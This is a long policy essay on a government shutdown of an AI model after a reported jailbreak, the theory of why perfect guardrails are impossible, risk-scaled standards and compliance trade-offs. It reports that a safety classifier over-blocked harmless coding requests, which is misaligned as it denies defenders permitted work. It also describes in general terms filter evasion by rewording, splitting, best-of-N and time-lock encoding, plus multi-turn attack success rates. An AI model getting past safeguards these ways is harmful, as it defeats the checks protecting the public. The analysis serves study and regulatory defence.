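Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. It found that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small and relatively cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the report's one demonstration of an exploit.

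This is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but it comes from the company with the most to lose. The open letter adds less support than the number of signatures suggests. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed it by 15 June, but Moussouris wrote that the colleagues who signed had not yet read Amazon's report. They could speak with authority about what other models can do and how defenders use them, but not about what Amazon had found.

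Anthropic's comparison showed only that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's examples, a limit that would remain even if an independent laboratory repeated it. A stronger model might use the same technique to find flaws that the weaker ones would miss, and easy examples can't reveal that. Testers would have to apply the technique to difficult code and compare Fable 5's results with those of the other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its public account doesn't describe such a test.

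Anthropic's draft severity scale shows how much depends on this point. The scores below are rough estimates from the public descriptions.

| Axis | Likely score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right | Weaker public models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | Low to moderate | The technique worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moderate | The request was simple, but the researchers did further work by hand |
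| Discoverability | Low at first, then high | Amazon reported it privately, but the press described it within days |

The jailbreak is rated CJS-0 if it scores zero for capability gain, whatever its other scores. If it scored even one point there, the other axes would also count, and the publicity would raise the total. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about the capability-gain score. Anthropic also drafted the scale after the order, with this dispute in mind, so it is not surprising that its own case gets the lowest rating.

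### The case for intervening

Weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, but an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. On this argument, the few flaws in Amazon's report matter less than the abilities restricted by the safeguard that Amazon bypassed.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, makes the argument more carefully in *AISN #75*. Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for the public. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so if people can easily jailbreak it, it could pose a risk serious enough to justify government action. Anthropic can't easily reject this reasoning, because it relies on the company's own judgement of the danger.

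It is unclear whether people could easily jailbreak Fable 5 in the way that mattered. Anthropic says that before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI also found none in July, but Anthropic had strengthened the classifiers by then, so that result is weak evidence about the version the government acted against.

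An official who learned on Thursday night that a simple rewording had defeated part of the safeguard could reasonably have feared that someone would soon find a worse jailbreak. That fear would have justified urgent testing, and maybe a short pause during the tests. It is a much weaker reason for a worldwide shutdown on Friday, particularly if the government hadn't given Anthropic enough detail to investigate.

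### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar and by then co-chair of a presidential advisory council, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks presented this as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand.

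An unnamed official went further in Axios' *They screwed us*, saying that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. This is true, since Anthropic had said publicly at launch that nobody could make a model completely resistant, but it doesn't show that the company knew of Amazon's technique beforehand. Another source, familiar with the administration's thinking, said Anthropic first responded that the problem wasn't real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

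Both sides agree that the government wanted Fable 5 withdrawn and that Anthropic did not withdraw it until it received the order. They disagree about whether Anthropic also refused to repair the safeguard. They could have left the same call with different impressions, because a company that says a finding is minor and asks for details may sound to an anxious official as if it is refusing to help. Anthropic built a repair within three weeks, but its best product was offline at the time, so this doesn't prove what it would have done otherwise.

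The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing to be threatened. The news outlet Semafor also reported suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

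Politics may have played a part too. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Stamos suggested that officials had either overreacted to a technical finding they didn't fully understand or, less charitably, wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked. Sacks denied any link to the earlier disputes. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by celebrating the order.

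Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, answered questions about the order before a House committee on 17 July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests AI models. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. These answers leave it unclear whether CAISI had examined Amazon's technique before the letter went out, less than 24 hours after Amazon's call.

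### What the government accepted

During the shutdown, Axios described making Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak as one way to end the dispute, but noted that this might not be achievable. It is unclear how seriously any official demanded it. Sacks said publicly that the government wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, which is a much smaller request. According to Fortune (2026), officials told the company that the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns, which could mean almost anything from repairing one weakness to proving that no others exist.

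The final terms required far less than perfect resistance. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many variations it had tried. The figure therefore shows that the company dealt with the reported technique, but gives little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one that used the same weakness.

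The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure suggests she was too pessimistic about a fix, but Anthropic's own description of the false alarms supports her prediction about defenders. After the models returned, she complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" stopped defenders from doing their work.

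Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. An attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment after 1 July might therefore have got much the same result from Opus 4.8. The new classifier adds protection only where Fable 5 can find something that Opus 4.8 can't. That difference may matter for difficult code, but the published descriptions of Amazon's report don't show that it mattered in Amazon's experiment.

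Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards in place when Commerce imposed the controls. But the public has only Anthropic's summary of their view. The Center for AI Safety noted reports that officials told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, which may be why there is no fuller account.

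The rest of the settlement concerned Anthropic's future conduct. According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide technical staff to help the testers. It would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes so they could test them independently. It also promised computing power for joint research and a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. Early access was voluntary under the executive order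 of 2 June, but Anthropic promised it while the government was deciding whether to let the company sell its main product.

### The standard that officials applied

Commerce lifted the controls even though Anthropic, in its announcement of the settlement, said it expected people to find more jailbreaks of Fable 5, including some narrow harmful ones. Officials had accepted a repair that worked nearly all the time against one known technique, along with a promise to cooperate when the next one appeared. They did not require the model to resist every jailbreak.

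Commerce's formal test was diversion, the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. In a statement reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The new classifier presumably reduced this risk a little for Fable 5. It can't explain why Mythos 5 was cleared too, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and Amazon's technique bypassed Fable's. Anthropic's promises, or a calmer second look at the evidence, more plausibly explain the decision on Mythos 5.

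Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. On 18 June, four House members from both parties had already asked for the criteria, and asked whether Commerce had tested other developers' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

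Stamos compared this with aviation, where, when a regulator grounds an aircraft, the manufacturer knows which rule it broke and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again. Anthropic had to find out by negotiating. The company learned what would satisfy Commerce in June, but another developer couldn't safely assume that a 99% block would be enough for a different jailbreak, or that the government would apply the same test.

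Later events make the original objection look even weaker. Since Fable 5.1, users have been able to ask directly for much of what Amazon's researchers had to reword their requests to get. Either officials decided that this ability was acceptable once other models had it too, or it had never been their main concern.

Other developers had reason to cooperate even without a clear rule. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to, though it was under no order to do so. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

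## Can a rule against all jailbreaks be met?

Neither the main laws on frontier models nor the settlement over Claude Fable 5 required perfect resistance to jailbreaks. A complete ban is tempting all the same, because it is simple to write and to enforce. The argument against it has four premises:

1. No known method makes a capable, openly available model proof against jailbreaks.
2. Nobody is likely to find one soon.
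3. A rule that forbids any jailbreak therefore forbids deployment.
4. Forbidding deployment costs more than it prevents.

If all four claims are true, the law should require something less than stopping every jailbreak. The technical claims hold up well, though mathematical results support them less than some headlines suggest. The claim that a ban on jailbreaks is a ban on deployment is too broad, and the claim about costs is probably false for some models.

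### The record of broken models

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested, and it broke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing in 2026. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that people will probably find universal ones eventually. Anthropic benefits if governments expect little of safeguards, but the institute doesn't sell models and so doesn't share that interest.

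Researchers have struggled with a simpler version of the problem for longer. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how researchers put stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car's vision system no longer recognised it. Retraining on altered images helps, but no set of training images covers every possible alteration. The paper quotes Nicholas Carlini, a specialist at Anthropic, as saying of the field's progress that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere."

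The record for language models is more encouraging. Expert attacks that once took minutes now often take hours, and FAR.AI's 1,500 prepared attacks produced no universal jailbreak of the two strongest models. But jailbreaks are only getting harder, and a ban on *any* jailbreak would also cover narrow ones and harmless bypasses of a safety margin. A developer might go a year without a publicly known universal jailbreak, but going a year without a narrow one seems much less likely.

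The second premise is a forecast, so the record can't prove it. Someone may discover a much better defence, but its developer still couldn't prove it had complied with a ban.

### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that perfect protection is impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training gives the bad part a small weight, α. A prompt changes the weights, because the model adapts to the text it is given. The team proved that if α is above zero and the two parts differ enough, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part. The length of prompt that guarantees this is:

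sentences needed = (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) ÷ β

Here β measures how different the two parts are, and ε is how far the model's behaviour may still be from the bad part's. The researchers estimate from tests on Llama models that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 18, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the bad part has a weight of about 15 in a billion, yet five sentences are enough to bring the model's behaviour that close to the bad part's. If the weight were a million times smaller, the prompt would need only about three more sentences.

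This explains well why refusal training alone fails, but it has limits as a claim about products. The theorem covers a model with fixed weights and no classifiers around it. In the experiments, "bad behaviour" meant a trait such as being disagreeable, which is very different from giving accurate instructions for a weapon. Wolf and colleagues also used a specially trained copy as a stand-in for a model's real bad part, which nobody can extract. The theorem also doesn't apply if α is exactly zero, meaning the developer has removed the behaviour altogether.

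In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters instead. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. A filter therefore can't reliably recognise all malicious code. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and produce answers of limited length.

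Their other argument does cover answers of limited length. Suppose a model can put its answer into any code the user chooses. Any harmless-looking answer could then be an encoded forbidden one. A filter that checks only the answer can't distinguish the two, so it must block every answer or none. This assumes that the model encodes perfectly and that the filter has no access to the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result fails for a filter that also checks the request, as Anthropic's newer exchange classifier does. They did not study filters that use the model's internal states.

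Splitting is harder to defend against. Glukhov and colleagues argue that it can defeat any filter that judges each conversation alone, provided the attacker knows how the pieces fit together, a requirement that rules out many beginners. Testers used roughly this method for most of their reported breaks of Fable 5.1, so three years of better classifiers have not removed the weakness.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no fast filter can tell innocent requests from harmful ones locked in cryptographic time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is a message that nobody can read without doing a set amount of computation. If a filter has much less computing power than the model it protects, the model can read a request locked in such a puzzle but the filter cannot.

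The theorem is proved only for some models. For the proof, Ball and colleagues built a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem when it suggests that the result holds for any filter-based system. But it also reports that a follow-up team exploited the same gap in computing power to get past the filters of several deployed chatbots. A developer can respond by giving the filter more computing power, which makes it more expensive to run, or by using probes that read the model's internal states. The theorem covers only filters outside the model, so it doesn't rule out probes.

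On 9 June 2026, three days before the order against Fable 5, NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) contains the proof, which adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every truth of arithmetic.

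Taken literally, the NIST claim is wrong, because "block every prompt" is a finite rule that no prompt can defeat. The agency presumably means guardrails that leave the system useful, but Vassilev's proof doesn't establish that every such set of guardrails has a prompt that evades it. The proof shows that a checker can't verify every statement about how short a program could be and still produce a particular prompt. A filter can block a request for a bomb without verifying any such statement.

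The most careful treatment is *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), which calls a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that could produce any text, an exact filter exists only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. No such algorithm exists for a policy defined by what a program will do when run. Every filter for such a policy therefore makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

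Even this doesn't show that a ban on jailbreaks is impossible to meet. A ban requires only that nothing forbidden gets through, so a filter can block any number of permitted texts and still comply. Even if it blocks infinitely many, they could all be texts that nobody would ever ask for. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that stops every forbidden output and blocks a permitted one less than, say, once in a million answers. The filter passes only a finite list of approved answers. That list would be far too long to compile, but this is a practical obstacle, so the first two premises have to rest mainly on the record.

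### Defences that come with a guarantee

Some researchers claim to have defences with a mathematical guarantee. Whether these contradict the first premise depends on what the guarantee covers. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a defence that should work on any language model, including those whose weights are secret. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) aims for safety "within a defined perturbation budget", meaning as long as the attacker changes no more than a certain amount of the prompt.

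Rewriting the whole request, or spreading it over ten messages, falls outside a budget of that kind. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers have built and tested most defences of this sort, including several with formal guarantees, against attacks that alter or add individual tokens. Such a guarantee may well be correct and still provide little assurance against role-play or gradual escalation.

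Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tried to measure whether more filtering eventually eliminates harmful output. They put several kinds of filter around a range of models and let the filters make more and more queries. Harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and every filter. But the filters were simple, and a keyword rule decided which answers counted as harmful. These crude methods may explain why harmful output never reached zero, so the result is weak evidence about what a good classifier could do.

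### Does a ban on jailbreaks ban deployment?

A developer facing a ban could try to remove the dangerous ability from the model it releases, which is the exception that Wolf and colleagues allow. This has not worked well for hacking so far, since Moonshot's filtered model kept most of its hacking skill. ARI adds that methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge leave some of it behind and make the model worse in general. Removal may be more promising for a small body of specialised knowledge, such as how to modify a particular pathogen, than for a skill that comes from ordinary programming.

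A developer would still violate a literal ban on jailbreaks if its model were filtered to have nothing dangerous to offer, because a user who gets past a refusal has still jailbroken the model. Releasing a weaker model would not solve this, because less capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. An old chatbot that could barely help a criminal would be as illegal as Fable 5. A rule against dangerous *help* would allow both the filtered model and the weak one, which is a strong reason to prefer that wording.

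Limiting access to verified users is a more serious alternative. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which Commerce cleared before Fable 5. There are few verified users, and they have reputations to lose. One of them could still jailbreak the model, so the surest way to comply with a ban would be to give them a version with no safeguards to bypass.

The most restrictive systems accept only approved requests and give only approved answers. Glukhov and colleagues say such a model would work like a large lookup table. A developer could in principle check every entry, but few people would want to use the model.

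For AI agents, which act through other software, a better option is a monitor outside the model. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions, provided it sees every action and can stop each one. If an agent must never transfer money, the monitor can block all transfers, even when a jailbreak has persuaded the model to attempt one. A zero-failure rule is reasonable for bans of this kind. The approach doesn't work when the harm is in the text itself, because the monitor would again have to judge what the text means.

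A narrower form of the third premise is therefore true. A ban on any jailbreak forbids the open release of a capable, general-purpose model with safeguards. That still covers every frontier developer's main products. Anthropic said that applying the June order's standard across the industry would essentially halt all new deployments. If anything, this understates the effect, because people can also jailbreak models already on the market.

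### When a ban is worth its cost

Some of the harm from keeping Fable 5 offline fell on defenders. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that more than 100 security experts and executives eventually signed the open letter against the controls. They argued that the order took the best tools away from people who protect systems, while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. If that is right, a ban on Fable 5 would have delayed attackers by some months at most. Amer and colleagues suggest that withholding information could also be dangerous, for example when a filter blocks an unfamiliar approach that would have revealed a flaw, but they don't claim to have found a case.

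The Center for AI Safety made the best reply in June, when it said that Anthropic had publicly released a model it considered too dangerous without safeguards, even though Anthropic said those safeguards could fail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" once models were capable enough in science and biology.

Anthropic answers that defence in depth brings Fable's risks down to about those of models already on the market. This position is coherent, because imperfect safeguards can still prevent much of the harm. If they stop 99% of misuse, a model that would have caused $1 billion of damage causes $10 million, and its benefits may easily exceed that.

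But the same arithmetic counts against release when the unprotected model is dangerous enough, because even one per cent of a catastrophe that kills millions is intolerable. So the fourth premise is plausible for a model that finds software flaws a few months before its rivals do, but false for one that could reliably guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus. Anthropic seems to accept this in principle, since it says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear statutory process.

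### Two models with the same success rate

Imagine two models that each give in to 1% of attacks. One can write convincing spam, and the other can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A rule that looks only at the attack success rate must treat them alike, which is plainly wrong. Amer and colleagues give a formula for the expected loss from attackers each time somebody uses a model. Multiplied by the number of uses, it becomes:

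expected harm per year = uses per year × share of uses by attackers × success rate × harm per success

All the figures below are invented. The $10 billion is the expected cost of a successful jailbreak, assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that it leads to an epidemic costing $10 trillion.

| | Spam model | Pathogen model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Share of uses by attackers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
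| Success rate | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harm per success | $10 | $10 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| Highest success rate if the limit is $1 million a year | 10% | 0.001% |

The pathogen model does 10,000 times as much expected harm, although it faces only ten attacks a year against the spam model's million. The last row turns the formula round to give a standard:

highest acceptable success rate = tolerable harm per year ÷ (attacks per year × harm per success)

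Under this standard, the spam model passes easily. The pathogen model has to become a thousand times more resistant, and a developer who can't achieve that is not allowed to release it openly. A risk-scaled standard can therefore lead to a ban on the most dangerous models without banning all the others. "Harm per success" should include only the harm a jailbreak adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, and the tolerable amount could reasonably be higher for a model with large benefits.

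### The numbers nobody has

The formula is hard to fill in for a real model. Developers can count only the attacks they detect. The harm per success is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how often a person with good instructions would go on to cause an epidemic, and there is no useful record of that. If the chance were one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the pathogen model's expected harm would fall to $1 million a year, exactly the limit. The model's legality would therefore depend on a disputed probability that no experiment can settle.

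Very low attack success rates are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.001% of attacks succeed, testers would need about 300,000 independent attempts with no successes. The rate can also jump from almost zero to almost 100% within hours if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak.

The ranking of the two models is much more certain than the totals. The estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 10,000 for the spam model to be the more dangerous one. Lawmakers could therefore sort models into a few broad bands of danger, as the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to do with their own models, and set a test for each band.

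Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule specify which errors it tolerates, at what rate, under what use and against which attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. For the most dangerous band, it might require that five specialists with a month and a $100,000 budget fail to get detailed help with a pathogen. A developer can pass or fail that test, but nobody can pass a test against all possible attackers. Choosing five people and one month would still involve a judgement about which attackers to worry about.

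Vassilev suggests aiming instead to make jailbreaks cost more than attackers can spend. This works well against crime for profit, because a spammer will give up once an attack costs more than it earns. It works less well against terrorism and espionage, since a state can afford almost any cost a developer could impose.

### Reasonable care

Courts already judge imperfect precautions under a reasonable-care standard, which makes a company liable if it failed to take precautions that a prudent company would have taken. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

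This test needs less information than a limit on total harm, because a court only has to compare outcomes with and without one particular safeguard. If a second classifier would cost $1 million and prevent between $50 million and $5 billion of harm, the developer should have installed it, wherever in that range the true figure lies. The cost should include the value lost when the classifier blocks harmless requests. Common industry practice is relevant but not decisive. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them.

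The weakness of a reasonable-care standard is that a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still release something too dangerous. If the best available safeguards leave a one-in-a-hundred chance of an epidemic each year, installing them carefully doesn't make the release acceptable. Courts also usually act after the damage, and no developer could pay for a pandemic. Reasonable care is a good test of how well a developer has protected a model, but deciding whether to release it requires judging the risk that remains.

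### Software, safes and aircraft

The closest comparison is ordinary software, which everyone accepts contains undiscovered flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires manufacturers to sell products without *known* exploitable vulnerabilities and to deal with new ones as they appear. Developers could meet a similar rule for jailbreaks, even though they couldn't meet a ban on all of them. However, a software patch usually removes a specific mistake, while a jailbreak exploits the model's ability to understand language, so blocking one version leaves countless rewordings. Vassilev makes this point when comparing jailbreaks with unknown software flaws. Jailbreaks can also harm people who have never used the model, whereas a company that runs flawed software can protect itself by installing the update.

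A rating for jailbreak resistance might resemble the ratings given to safes. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company, rates some safes by how long they withstand skilled testers with specified tools, such as 15 or 30 minutes. Insurers can then require a better safe for more valuable contents, so the standard rises with the risk. The UK institute's measurements of expert time are similar. However, a half-hour delay is useful in a bank because an alarm may bring the police, and opening one safe doesn't open any others. Someone attacking a chatbot can spread the work over weeks and several accounts, then share the result with thousands of people. ARI lists difficulty, expense and risk as the three ways to deter an attacker, and notes that extra layers of filtering increase the difficulty and expense but not the risk of punishment.

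Aviation has the failure-rate figures that AI lacks. US and European regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and they tolerate minor failures more often. Engineers can support such figures because parts wear out in measurable ways and separate systems mostly fail independently. ARI does a similar calculation for AI, in which five independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks let through only 0.001%. That would be just enough for the imaginary pathogen model. But an attacker looks for the one request that gets through all five layers, so the layers' failures aren't independent and the true figure could be far higher. To stop hijackers, aviation regulators require locked cockpit doors and passenger screening rather than a maximum failure rate, and they revise those rules when someone finds a way round them.

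## Where compliance duties hinder security and where they help

Complying with a rule may make a developer's model easier to attack. The rule might require the developer to publish details of its defences, for example, or to delete records that would reveal an attack. Some of these conflicts have already changed products, while others are still conjecture.

### Disclosure and secrecy

California requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and the EU's Code of Practice has them describe their safeguards to the AI Office. An attacker who knew exactly what a classifier flags could write prompts to avoid it. The closest evidence is that the UK AI Security Institute successfully attacked GPT-5.6 when it had OpenAI's policy wording. But the same team breaks models without that help, and no law requires developers to publish nearly that much detail. No publicly documented attack seems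 to have started from a legally required report, so the conflict between disclosure and security is conjectural.

The rules also let developers withhold some information from the public. California's SB 53 allows redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as the developer explains them where it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. The EU Code calls for only a public summary, without details that would weaken the safeguards. The greater risk may be too much redaction, because a developer could use these exemptions to hide a weak safeguard.

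The MLCommons benchmark is a reasonable model for deciding what to publish. Maple and colleagues published their scoring rules, the error rates of their automated judges and the average results for each hazard. They withheld the attacks, the altered prompts, the code and the instructions for the judges. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine this material under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks. The team assumed it could never take back anything it published, and considered the worst realistic harm from each item. For each hazard, it asked whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, since publishing a method does more damage when they lack information.

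Disclosure was sometimes safer than secrecy. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that publishing individual models' results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it. MLCommons expects to publish these results once it can give margins of error.

FAR.AI made a similar compromise with its own tests. Timm and colleagues sent the developers an unredacted report before publishing a redacted one. Governments, safety institutes and established security researchers can ask for the full version. A law could likewise require public results, give regulators the detailed evidence and let them challenge redactions.

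### Stored conversations and privacy

A developer that deletes each conversation immediately can't compare it with later ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A single refused request looks unremarkable, but hundreds of near-identical ones in an hour are a strong sign of an attack.

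Many business customers don't want AI providers to keep their data. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold information that only certain people may see, and some buy AI services with "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps nothing after answering. EU privacy law also forbids companies from keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires. It probably permits 30 days' storage for a genuine security purpose, so storing data that long conflicts more with customers' contracts and the rules of their industries than with privacy law.

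When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required these customers to let it store their conversations for 30 days. By default, no employee can read them. A few approved reviewers can read flagged conversations, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic admitted in June that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

In August OpenAI offered those customers an alternative, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related conversations. The conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected misuse but doesn't see the text. The next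 day, according to The Stack, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas said his company was working on something similar with more than 100 customers.

Anthropic's version keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer's staff. That works well if a thief has stolen a bank's login details, because the bank will want to know, but badly if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's design seems better for that case, since OpenAI gets a signal it can act on. Both designs may also make it harder to connect the parts of an attack spread over several customers.

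As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days of storage as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but eligible companies can use all three without storage until the new system is ready. Anthropic has therefore accepted less monitoring of these customers in the meantime, presumably because it considers them low-risk or needs their business.

This conflict has already made both companies redesign their services. It is less clear how much security is at stake, since neither has published how many attacks it caught only because it had kept the data.

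### Approval and the speed of repair

The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence than it seems that government approval delays repairs. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, but the model was offline throughout, so nobody could use the jailbreak on it. The pressure may also have made Anthropic work faster.

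A rule that required approval for every change to a live model would be more dangerous because it could delay security fixes. If a developer had a fix ready two days after someone published a universal jailbreak, a 30-day review could give attackers another month to use it. No EU or US law on frontier models requires such approval, so this harm is hypothetical.

Review before release has clear benefits. It let OpenAI work on the jailbreaks that the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 before launching the model. A good rule would keep that review but let developers tighten a safeguard immediately and tell the regulator within a few days. They would need another review before loosening one substantially. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get a plan for future changes approved in advance, then make those changes without applying again.

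Officials would still have to check emergency repairs afterwards, because a hurried repair can block too much, as Fable 5's June classifier did. Anthropic's settlement with Commerce roughly follows this approach. The company promised to share new safeguards for testing, but it did not promise to wait for permission before using them.

### Training to the test

A law that requires a certain score encourages developers to raise the score with as little effort as possible. They could train a model on the test prompts, if these are public, or tune its answers to score well with a public judge. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a study that found most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. A developer could also train the model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, which is one possible explanation for the negative gaps in the MLCommons results. Nobody has shown that a developer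 did this to satisfy a regulator.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, found stronger evidence that a fixed test can pass the wrong models. It attacked 15 closed models from five companies with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 longer conversations, in which the attacker responded to refusals. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives some of the success rates.

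| Model | Single prompts | Adaptive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11–16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Under 35% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

A rule based on single-prompt tests would have ranked GPT-5.4 above Nova 2 Lite, although Nova was the most resistant of the 15 models to attacks spread over a conversation. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate of such attacks by more than 40 percentage points, so a pass in one mode would have been a poor guide to Grok's resistance in the other.

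Better test design can ease most of this conflict. Scale AI keeps some of its Fortress prompts private and also tests for over-refusal. A regulator could also replace test prompts regularly, disguise harmless requests in the same ways as harmful ones, and give skilled testers a fixed number of hours to attack the model in its default settings. The results would be harder to reproduce, so developers would need a way to challenge them, such as an appeal to auditors who can see the hidden prompts.

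### Access for defenders

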